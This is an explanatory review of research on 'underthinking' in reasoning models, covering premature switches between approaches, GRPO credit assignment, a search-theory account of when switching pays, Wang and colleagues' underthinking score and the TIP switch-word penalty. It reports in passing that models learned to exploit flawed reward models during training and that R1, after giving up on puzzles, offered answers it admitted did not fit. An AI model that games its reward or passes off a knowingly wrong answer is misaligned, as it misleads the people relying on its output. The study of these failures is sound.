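# Premature thought switching and abandoned subgoals in reasoning models

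## Traces, subgoals and when it is right to change approach

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of it reads like scratch work. The model names an approach, works on it for a while, then writes "alternatively" and starts on another. Some of the dropped approaches were dead ends, but others would have led to the right answer if the model had kept going.

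Since January 2025, researchers have been measuring how often models drop approaches that would have worked, how much this lowers accuracy, and what makes models do it less often. Dropping approaches this way also affects how well a trace predicts what a model will do, since a model may write "first I will find x" and never find x. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen family, because outsiders can read their full traces.

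### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position $t$ it computes a score, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The scores depend on all the text so far: the problem plus the trace up to that point. The softmax function turns these logits $z_{t,v}$ into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'})}$$

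The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Suppose that after a line of algebra only three tokens are possible: "So" with a logit of 2, "Alternatively" with 1 and "Wait" with 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so from the same text, roughly one run in four turns to another approach while most continue with the current one. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax makes the most likely token even more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested its model at a temperature of 0.6, which in this example would raise "So" to 0.82 and lower "Alternatively" to 0.15.

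This loop has no separate list of unfinished subgoals. When a model returns to an approach it left, it does so because the earlier text is still in its input and makes the tokens that resume the work more likely.

### The parts of a trace

Take an easy problem: two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 21, so what is the sum of their cubes? An invented trace might run:

> I'll find the two numbers first and then cube them. They are the roots of t² − 10t + 21 = 0. The discriminant is 100 − 84 = 16. Alternatively, I can use x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y). That gives 1000 − 630 = 370.

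The opening sentence is a plan sentence, which describes the model's next step or how it will proceed. The two numbers are a subgoal, an intermediate result identified in the trace as something to obtain. A thought is a stretch of the trace that follows one approach, so there are two thoughts here, one on the quadratic and one on the identity. The switch is the point where the first thought ends and the second begins. "Alternatively" marks the switch here, but a model can also change approach without such a word, or write the word and continue with the same approach.

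The trace never reaches its subgoal, although one more line would have given the roots, 3 and 7, and their cubes, 27 and 343. An approach is viable while it can still lead to a correct solution. The quadratic was viable when the model left it, so the switch was premature, even though the invented trace still gets the right answer. If the product had been 22 and the model had been looking for two whole numbers, switching would have been justified because no whole numbers fit.

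### What the reward covers

Training gives a model little direct reason to finish what it announces. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. It placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote 16 traces, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared each trace's reward $r_i$ with those of the group:

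$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes the tokens of trace $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If 4 of the 16 traces are correct and all are properly formatted, each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The formula contains no token position. As a result, every token in a trace receives the same credit when the reward depends only on the output, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves. If a correct trace dropped three viable approaches before the fourth one worked, every token gets +1.73, including each "alternatively". A wrong trace that began well and then went off track gets −0.58 on the good beginning too.

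If finishing an approach makes correct answers more frequent, traces that do so will be rewarded more often, so over many samples training will still favour them indirectly, though the signal is noisy. One remedy is a process reward model, a second model that scores intermediate steps, but DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit their flaws during training. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) proposes crediting each step in a trace according to whether later reasoning uses it.

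During training with the answer-only reward, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The count of words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", "however", "mistake" and "retry", grew five- to sevenfold in its traces. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

### Subgoal setting and backtracking as trained habits

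Changing course helped these models improve. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target (for example, making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Both models started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%. From the start, Qwen's outputs had shown more of four behaviors: subgoal setting, backtracking, verification, and backward chaining (reasoning from the target towards the inputs).

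To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example traces that displayed them before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then caught up with Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left its score at 30–35%, so extra length did not cause the improvement. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This is good causal evidence that the habits matter for one puzzle and models of this size.

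In models that had seen examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. The weakening may be because Countdown suits trial and error, since late in training Qwen began trying one combination after another without comment. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other habits.

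*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a wider comparison, which used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' traces, compared with 3–15% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Considering alternatives (labelled "hypothesis testing") appeared in 22–52%, compared with 4–18%. Planning hardly differed on two text benchmarks, at 87–91% compared with 84–92%. Rates near 90% have little room to rise, and a yes-or-no label doesn't measure the length or quality of a plan, so the reasoning models' plans could still have been longer or better.

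They also generated eight traces per question with the small model Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems, to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. For the model's thinking version, accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher in traces with self-correction, but only 5 points higher in traces that considered alternatives. These are correlations, but they suggest that correcting a step is different from switching to another approach.

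Definitions of backtracking tend to specify why the model switches. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a general-purpose reasoning model, uses a trace classifier that counts a step as backtracking only if the model abandons a failed approach and turns to another. By that definition, the switch in the cubes trace is not backtracking, because nothing had failed.

### Underthinking and overthinking

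Underthinking, a term from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), means leaving viable approaches before they are worked out. Overthinking means continuing to work on what is already settled, such as checking 370 for the fifth time. Both can occur in one trace, and the obvious remedy for either can worsen the other. For example, cutting traces short limits overthinking but may also cut off an approach that needed another thousand tokens.

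Overthinking is common. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined traces from five reasoning models and identified the earliest step at which a trial answer matched the final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after that step. This share measures redundancy and includes traces whose final answers were wrong.

Continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer can also make the final answer wrong. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every step and forced the model to answer from each partial trace. They count everything after the first correct answer as overthinking, and call it verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it is not. Among models that reason about images, harmful overthinking affected 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. Testing every partial trace gives a lucky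 guess many chances to count as a solution, which would inflate these figures. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guesses should succeed more often on multiple-choice questions, where they found less harmful overthinking.

Papers do not distinguish consistently between "underthinking" and "overthinking". *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "underthinking" for models that reason too little on hard problems, whether or not they switch. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the failure to explore promising paths under overthinking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also treats abandonment as a sign of overthinking, and reports that explicit changes of strategy, counted from phrases such as "this approach is wrong", are 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in incorrect traces. Some of those statements will have been true, and hard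 problems produce both more wrong answers and more reasons to try something else, so a raw count of switches cannot separate premature ones from justified ones.

### When a switch saves work

Search theory offers a way to see when leaving an approach makes sense. Suppose a solver has two approaches. Approach A has probability $p_A$ of success and needs $c_A$ more tokens to carry through; B has $p_B$ and $c_B$. The solver tries one and, if it fails, tries the other. The expected costs are:

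- A first: $c_A + (1 - p_A)\,c_B$
- B first: $c_B + (1 - p_B)\,c_A$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $p_B c_A - p_A c_B$, which is negative exactly when $p_A/c_A > p_B/c_B$. The order with less expected work therefore starts with the approach that has the higher ratio of success probability to remaining work. In their 1975 report *Optimal Detection Search*, Kadane and Simon proved a general version for any number of options, with constraints on their order.

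Suppose approach A has a 0.5 probability of working and needs 600 more tokens, while approach B has the same probability and needs 1,000. Trying A first takes 600 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,100 tokens on average, and trying B first takes 1,000 + 0.5 × 600 = 1,300, so the solver should stay with A. If evidence against A, such as an equation that looks unsolvable, then lowers its probability to 0.2, trying A first takes 600 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,400 tokens on average. Trying B first still takes 1,300, so switching is justified. The two orders take the same number of tokens on average when A's probability is 0.3.

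Only the tokens still needed count, and this favours persistence. If A also needed 1,000 tokens at the outset, the two approaches started equal, but after 400 tokens of uneventful progress A needs only 600 more and is the better choice. In this model, an approach that was worth starting stays worth finishing until its chances of success fall or another approach's rise, so switching halfway with no new evidence is a mistake.

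The example assumes that the approaches are independent, that the solver can resume A where it left off, and that it can recognise success. If both approaches rest on the same misreading of the problem, the failure of A makes B less likely to work too. If returning to A meant starting again at 1,000 tokens, trying B first would take 1,500 tokens, and staying with A would take fewer even at a probability of 0.2. The order does not affect the chance that at least one approach works, unless a token limit ends the trace before the second attempt finishes.

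Subgoals complicate the rule, since reaching one seldom answers the question by itself. In *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991), Geiger and Barnett describe an example with eight possible steps, some of which become available only after others. One step takes 10 units of effort and has a 0.1 chance of success, the worst ratio of success to effort among the eight. But it opens up another step that takes 1 unit and succeeds with probability 0.8. Together the pair has a ratio of about 0.069, better than most of the other steps, so the optimal search begins with the first of them. A solver that judged each step by its immediate payoff would leave that step until last. Geiger and Barnett also show that when a solution requires several subgoals together, the best order can depend on what the search turns up, in which case no fixed plan is optimal.

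A switch can be right under the ratio rule and still count as premature. When A has a probability of 0.2, leaving it is the better bet on the evidence at that moment, but A may still be viable, and an experimenter who can check will then record a premature switch. Even a solver that always followed the rule would make some premature switches, so finding them in a trace does not prove bad judgement. Preventing such switches and seeing whether accuracy rises provides stronger evidence.

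### Test sets and scores

Most of the experiments use three sets of questions:

- MATH500 has 500 high-school competition problems, graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 harder problems a year, each with a number as its answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

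The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Because sampling is random, testers generate $k$ answers per question, take the fraction that are correct, and average this over the questions. DeepSeek-AI used 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA and 16 for MATH500. Its R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 97.3% on MATH500, so MATH500 leaves little room for improvement. One problem in a single year of AIME counts for 3.3 points, so a gain of a point or two means little unless it is measured over many samples.

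## The 2025 study that named underthinking

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent AI Lab, looked into why reasoning models wrote such long traces on problems they got wrong. They studied two open models, QwQ-32B-Preview (an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team) and DeepSeek-R1, plus a preview of R1 available to them only through a website, at 50 messages a day. They used questions from MATH500, GPQA Diamond and AIME. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year, with "Long Reasoning Models" in its title instead of "o1-Like LLMs". In the conference abstract, Wang and colleagues repeat the preprint's claims without giving figures or mentioning any change to its numbers.

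### Cutting traces into thoughts

To count thoughts, Wang and colleagues first read some of QwQ's traces and collected phrases that tend to accompany a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional chat model from Meta, to find every such phrase in each trace and classify it as marking a real change of approach or as a habit of style. They divided the traces into thoughts only at the real changes.

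They give no error rate for this step, and a method that starts from phrases will miss any switch that happens without one. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that got stuck on a problem about regular polygons after a long discussion of angles and arcs. It then wrote "Let me think about the coordinates" and switched to algebra, using none of the usual switch words. They detected the switch from the model's next-token probabilities, which were unusually spread out just before and just after the change. Missing a switch merges two thoughts into one, which lowers the count of thoughts and can change where the first good thought seems to end.

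### Longer wrong answers

On MATH500, all the models wrote more thoughts and more tokens on harder problems, so Wang and colleagues used only the level-5 problems for the rest of their analysis. On AIME 2024, the reasoning models' wrong answers had 3.25 times as many tokens as their right ones and 5.18 times as many thought switches, so the average thought in a wrong answer must have been shorter, by about a third. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote about the same amount whether they were right or wrong.

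Wang and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to the extra switching. But they did not compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, so harder problems could also explain the pattern. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two models' wrong answers on the MATH dataset averaged more than 6,000 tokens and their right answers fewer than 3,000, but it also leaves the cause open. The models may have recognised harder questions and adapted to them, or longer reasoning may have introduced more mistakes.

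Comparing answers to the same problem controls for differences between problems. *ShorterBetter* (2025) generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems with two small models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs), and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 more for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with 100 answers per question from reasoning models and 256 from conventional ones. Wrong answers were also longer in the reasoning models, but the gap was small in all the conventional models except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

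So differences in difficulty between problems can't be the whole explanation. But a gap within one problem does not show that the model abandoned an approach that could have worked. Suppose a model tries approaches one at a time, each with a 10% chance of working, and leaves an approach only when it can no longer succeed. The model stops when one works or after ten failures. It solves 65% of its problems, using about 4.6 thoughts on average when it succeeds and always 10 when it fails. Wrong answers contain more than twice as many thoughts because the model stops early only when an approach works, and repeated attempts at a single problem would show the same gap.

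Some long wrong traces probably do arise in this way. Peng and colleagues collected traces whose first thought was wrong, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had the original models continue from the end of that thought. The models were right to leave their first approach in these traces, but they usually still failed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 13.2% of the time, after writing another 7,838 tokens on average, and Qwen3-8B did so 23.5% of the time, after another 9,830.

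### Judging the abandoned thoughts

Wang and colleagues identified two possible causes of frequent switching. The model might find a promising approach but abandon it, which is underthinking, or it might not understand the problem and move from one ineffective approach to another. To tell these apart, they checked whether each thought in a wrong answer could have led to the right one.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judged whether each thought was correct. Each judge received the problem, one thought from the trace and the correct answer. It was instructed to check the thought, then continue the same line of reasoning to the end if it could lead to the correct answer, and otherwise to write "None". It also gave a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2.

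By this test, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, and in more than half of them over 10% of the thoughts were correct. A notable share of the first few thoughts were also judged correct. If these judgments are right, the models were at some point on a path to the answer in most of their failures.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on QwQ's answers to 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They took the last thought of each trace and labeled it correct if the final answer was correct. This gave 35 correct thoughts and 55 incorrect ones, and the researchers shortened the correct thoughts so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens. The judges were right on 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they wrongly passed 10 of the 55 incorrect thoughts.

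This error rate matters for the 70% figure because a trace is included if even one of its thoughts passes. If the judges wrongly passed 18% of dead ends independently, a trace of six dead ends would have a 70% chance of containing a thought judged correct. Wang and colleagues' main example has 25 thoughts. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since one mistake about a problem may lead a judge to misjudge every thought about it in the same way, which would reduce the effect. The judges also made the opposite error, rejecting 6 of the 35 correct thoughts. Still, false passes could account for a good part of the 70%.

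The validation task was also easier than the real one. A last thought usually ends in an answer, which the judge can compare with the correct answer it has been given. An abandoned thought often stops before reaching an answer, so the judge must work out where it would have led.

A judge given the answer can look for steps that connect a vague idea to it, including steps that the original model would never have found. The instruction to write "None" when unsure guards against forced completions, but the judge still has the answer. Wang and colleagues do not test how much this affects the judgements, for example by repeating them with the answer hidden.

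Models can be far better at recognising answers than at finding them. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, tested models on 594 word puzzles from the Sunday Puzzle, a segment on the American radio network NPR. R1 solved 36% of them. They then showed R1 a correct and an incorrect response to each of 69 puzzles that OpenAI's o1 had solved but R1 never had. R1 picked the correct response about 96% of the time. They chose these puzzles partly because the answers are easy to check, so the gap may be narrower in mathematics.

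A fairer test would have the same model continue without seeing the answer. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) did this in *Beyond the Last Answer* with seven open models on AIME 2024 and 2025. They cut each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then had the model continue from each cut to a final answer. On some problems where the original trace ended in a wrong answer, the correct answer was the most common one among the continuations. But the model was free to change approach after each cut, so a correct continuation doesn't prove that the approach it had been following was viable.

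Peng and colleagues tried to rule out that possibility. They gave the model only the question and one abandoned thought, and almost entirely prevented it from writing words such as "wait", "but" and "however", so that it would continue in one direction. They counted the thought as promising only if this continuation reached the correct answer. This test is stricter, but the model still sees the question and may solve the problem from scratch. Qwen3-8B solves 91% of MATH500 unaided, so on most of those problems a correct answer would be weak evidence that the thought was promising. Comparing the success rate with and without the thought would show how much it contributed. Later experiments avoid this problem by using puzzles in which a program can check exactly which branches are viable.

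### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues also wanted a measure of how much of a wrong answer came after the model had already found a good approach. If a wrong answer has $L$ tokens and its first correct thought ends at token $c$, the share that came afterwards is

$$u = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The underthinking score is the average of $u$ over all the wrong answers in a test set. If no thought in an answer is correct, Wang and colleagues set $c = L$, so the answer contributes 0. They treat such cases as a lack of understanding, not as underthinking.

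Their main example comes from QwQ-32B-Preview. The problem gives two equations in $x$ and $y$, and in its first thought the model notices that they resemble the equations of ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). Setting the two expressions equal would have been a valid way forward. The thought ends at token 411, and the model then goes through 24 more thoughts and 7,270 more tokens before it guesses an answer. The whole response has 7,681 tokens, so its score is

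$$1 - \frac{411}{7681} \approx 0.946$$

The average scores, multiplied by 100, were as follows, with each model's accuracy in brackets:

| Model | MATH500, level 5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.2 (84.3%) | 48.3 (59.6%) | 65.0 (46.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 61.5 (83.6%) | not tested | 75.7 (46.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.4 (92.5%) | 58.8 (73.2%) | 37.0 (73.3%) |

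R1 is the most accurate model on all three test sets, yet it has the worst underthinking score on two of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 writes longer and less effective reasoning when it is unsure. This would raise the score even if R1 abandoned no more good approaches than QwQ. If the first correct thought ends at token 1,000, a response that stops at token 2,000 scores 0.5 and one that stops at token 20,000 scores 0.95. Wang and colleagues also found that the wrong answers of more advanced models contain fewer correct thoughts. This is compatible with a higher score because the formula ignores every correct thought after the first.

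The score also depends on which problems a model gets wrong, because it averages over wrong answers only. Imagine a model that fails on 20 problems out of 100. In ten of the failures it drops a good approach early and scores 0.9, and in the other ten it never finds a good approach and scores 0, so the average is 0.45. If a new version learns to solve the second ten, the average doubles to 0.9, although the model abandons the same good approaches as before. If it instead learns to finish the approaches it used to drop, the average falls to 0.

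In a revision from February 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced a weighted score that counts each correct answer as 0. In the imaginary case, the weighted score correctly stays at 0.09 when the model learns to solve the ten baffling problems. This deals with the changing denominator, but the weighted score, like the original, still treats every correct answer as free of premature switches. Peng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500 and Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 often had, early in the trace, a thought that could lead to the right answer, and then switched thoughts many more times. Neither score counts those switches if the final answer is correct.

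R1's low score on AIME 2024 is based on only eight wrong answers, so a single trace could move it by as much as 12.5 points. Dividing R1's weighted score on that test by its error rate gives an unweighted score of about 56, well above the 37.0 in the table. QwQ's scores are also unstable. When Wang and colleagues measured it again with four attempts per question, as the baseline for a penalty on switch words proposed in the same paper, its score rose from 58.2 to 71.1 on MATH500, from 48.3 to 59.1 on GPQA Diamond and from 65.0 to 72.4 on AIME 2024. On MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, these changes are larger than the differences between QwQ and R1 in the table, so the ranking of the two models is unreliable.

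A model can also get a high underthinking score if it solves a problem early, reconsiders its answer and switches to a wrong one, because everything after the first correct thought counts as underthinking. Caldarella and colleagues would call this harmful overthinking. The model did finish its approach, so telling it to persist with approaches for longer would not directly address the mistake.

*PREMISE* (2025), a paper on prompts that shorten mathematical reasoning, offers a definition that doesn't require judging individual thoughts. For a wrong trace of length $L$, it finds the shortest opening stretch that some correct trace also begins with, calls its length $k^*$, and sets the score to $1 - k^*/L$. Taken literally, this gives nearly every wrong trace a score close to 1, because almost any opening token can begin a correct solution and $k^*$ is therefore usually 1. The ellipse example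 would score 0.9999 whatever its first thought contained. The score should instead depend on how likely the model is to reach the answer from a given point, and whether a switch lowers that chance.

### Models that wrote "I give up"

On the radio puzzles, models sometimes stopped early in another way, by giving up. Wu and colleagues found the words "I give up" in R1's output on 142 of the 594 puzzles, about 24%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking mode on, wrote them on 18 puzzles.

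After giving up, R1 sometimes gave a final answer that had not appeared anywhere in its trace. The answer to one puzzle was a five-letter, two-syllable word that gains a syllable when its middle letter changes to the one before it in the alphabet. R1 tried "cabin" and "bread", gave up, and answered "penne" and "penné". In other cases, R1's answer broke the puzzle's rules, and its output acknowledged the poor fit. Asked for an eight-letter, three-syllable word with an "i" in every syllable but no "i" sound (the answer is "daiquiri"), R1 wrote that it had to give up but needed to provide something, and went with "queueing", which it called "a stretch". Hundreds of listeners had sent in correct answers to both puzzles.

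In their February revision, Wang and colleagues describe giving up as a form of underthinking. A model that gives up abandons the whole problem, which is underthinking in their sense only if it had a viable approach at the time. Wu and colleagues did not test for that. They found that R1 solved 62% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts, compared with 36% on average in a single attempt. R1 could therefore solve many of the puzzles it failed on a given try, but a new attempt may succeed through a different approach from the one it had dropped.

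One of their examples fits the definition better. The puzzle describes a famous person with three names. The first and last letters of each name, in order, spell a European city and lake. The answer is the journalist Lulu Garcia-Navarro, whose name gives "Lugano". R1 and Claude both came up with Lugano and returned to it several times, so they only had to find a matching name. R1 decided that such a person was "not likely" to exist, and Claude stopped because there were too many names to search. Wu and colleagues call these failures underthinking.

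Such repeated returns may be common in long traces. Wu and colleagues extracted the candidate answers from the traces of R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found that, beyond a certain length, the models stopped producing new candidates and went back over old ones. If the same happens in mathematics, some of the 418% increase in switches comes from models returning to approaches they had already tried.

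## Penalising switch words during decoding

If a model loses correct answers by abandoning good approaches, making it stay on each approach longer should raise its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with the thought switching penalty (TIP), a decoding rule that makes switch words less likely for a set number of tokens after a thought begins. They adapted it from machine translation, where a similar penalty discourages systems from skipping parts of a sentence. TIP changes how the software picks each token but not the model itself, so anyone who can run an open model can use it without training.

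### How the penalty works

The rule needs a list of switch words $S$, a strength $\alpha$ and a duration $\beta$. If the current thought began at position $s$, the software adjusts the logits before each softmax:

$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,v \in S,\; t - s < \beta\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when $v$ is a switch word and fewer than $\beta$ tokens have passed since the thought began. Otherwise it equals 0 and the logit is unchanged.

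Take $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, the values that Wang and colleagues settled on. Suppose that 200 tokens into a thought, the model gives "alternatively" a probability of 0.30. Subtracting 3 from its logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the other words keep their weights. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

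The penalty ends 600 tokens into the thought, after which a switch word that the model would give a probability of 0.30 gets 0.30 again. When the model switches, $s$ moves to the first token of the new thought and the 600-token window starts over.

The effect builds up within a window. Suppose "alternatively" has a probability of 0.30 at each of ten points in a thought. The model avoids the word at all ten only 3% of the time without the penalty, compared with 81% of the time with it. But a word with a very high probability can still get through, since the penalty only lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.49.

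Wang and colleagues give "alternatively" as their example of a switch word, but other lists are much broader. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes TIP alongside NOWAIT, a method that almost completely bans certain words, and names 17 common targets, including "wait", "but", "check", "now" and "any". However, "wait" and "check" often introduce a correction, which Nyandwi and colleagues found more closely tied to right answers than considering alternatives. Penalising "wait" could therefore suppress correction, a more useful habit than switching.

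### Tuning the strength and duration

Wang and colleagues chose their settings by running QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023. They report results for 20 combinations of penalty strength ($\alpha$, from 3 to 20) and window length ($\beta$, from 300 to 700 tokens). The best combination, $\alpha = 3$ with $\beta = 600$, scored 39.8%.

Accuracy varies unevenly across the grid. At $\alpha = 3$, it is 35.2%, 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1% as the window grows in steps of 100 tokens. Averaged over the five windows, $\alpha = 3$ is the worst of the four strengths, at 38.0%, and $\alpha = 20$ is the best, at 38.7%. A strength of 20 multiplies a word's weight by about two billionths, which effectively bans the word while the window lasts. The grid therefore gives little reason to prefer a light penalty to a ban. It also omits the accuracy without a penalty, so it doesn't show how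 much any setting helped on these problems.

### Results on the test sets

They then applied the chosen settings, without retuning, to three test sets and two more models. The arrows run from ordinary decoding to decoding with the penalty:

| Model and test set | Accuracy (%) | Switch words per response | Average gap between them (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 level 5 | 83.1 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 5.7 | 446 → 518 |
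| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6 → 59.1 | 21.1 → 7.3 | 357 → 433 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3 → 44.1 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 460 → 516 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4 → 64.1 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 820 → 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8 → 74.8 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 580 → 942 |

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, but the gains had little relation to the share of switch words removed. On AIME, QwQ used only 14% fewer switch words and gained 5.8 points. On GPQA, it used 65% fewer and gained 1.5 points, while R1 used 59% fewer and gained 1.0. Fewer switches may still have caused the gains, because some of these models had less room to improve than others.

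Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems, or 960 per score, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.3 points. QwQ's gain is more than twice that, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it. The other two models' gains are small enough that luck could explain them.

Sampling more responses doesn't enlarge the set of problems. A gain of 5.8 points equals 1.7 problems out of 30, so three problems on which QwQ's success rate rose from 10% to 68% could produce the whole gain. Another year's contest might contain six such problems or none. The result is good evidence that the penalty helped QwQ on these 30 problems, but much weaker evidence of the size of the effect on competition mathematics in general.

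The penalty also increased the range of problems that QwQ could solve. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. For R1, that chance stayed at 89.8%.

### Voting and prompting

The gains were larger with majority voting, which samples several responses and takes the most common answer. With four responses per vote, QwQ rose from 43.7% to 51.4% on AIME 2024, and with 16 it rose from 44.6% to 53.9%. R1 gained 2.0 points with four responses and 2.4 with 16. Voting can magnify a small improvement because a correct answer usually wins once it becomes even slightly more common than the leading wrong answer. Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes per setting, but they drew them all from the same 32 responses per problem, so the voting results do not independently confirm the single-response results.

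Simply taking the shortest of 16 responses, with no penalty, worked better than voting with the penalty for two of the models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.5% instead of 72.3%, and R1 scored 83.2% instead of 82.1%. Adding the penalty to the shortest-response rule raised their scores by only 0.4 and 0.1 points, but it raised QwQ's by 5.8.

Asking the model to persist was less effective than the penalty. Wang and colleagues prompted R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. It scored 72.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.8% without the prompt. It used fewer switch words, 12.0 instead of 13.8, but the average gap between them shrank from 580 tokens to 520. The prompt also asked for brief responses and concise solutions, which could discourage the model from finishing long approaches, so the result does not reliably show whether a model can persist on request.

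In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried a plainer instruction on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, asking it to explore each idea thoroughly before moving on. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 29.0% with the instruction and 28.9% without it.

### Tests by other groups

The same comparison included TIP, which raised the 1.5B model from 28.9% to 31.3%. That gain is about the size of the sampling error, even with 32 responses per problem. The penalty may also not account for the whole gain, because *SmartSwitch* used the prompt about completing every idea as the template for its TIP runs.

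Peng and colleagues ran a wider test in 2026, with four models and a limit of 14,336 tokens per response. Besides MATH500 and AIME 2024, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The first four columns of figures give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the average number of tokens over the four test sets:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | Tokens |
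|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.0 → 82.2 | 27.5 → 30.4 | 81.9 → 81.6 | 30.3 → 29.5 | 6,682 → 6,591 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 92.6 | 62.1 → 58.3 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 71.8 → 81.1 | 6,122 → 6,046 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.6 → 93.0 | 60.4 → 62.5 | 94.8 → 94.7 | 70.1 → 73.5 | 5,001 → 4,998 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 → 94.2 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 95.7 → 95.9 | 82.6 → 82.0 | 5,681 → 5,723 |

Most of the changes are tiny. The AIME scores come from eight runs, so each difference has a standard error of up to 4.6 points, and neither the 1.5B model's gain nor Qwen3-8B's loss is strong evidence of a real effect.

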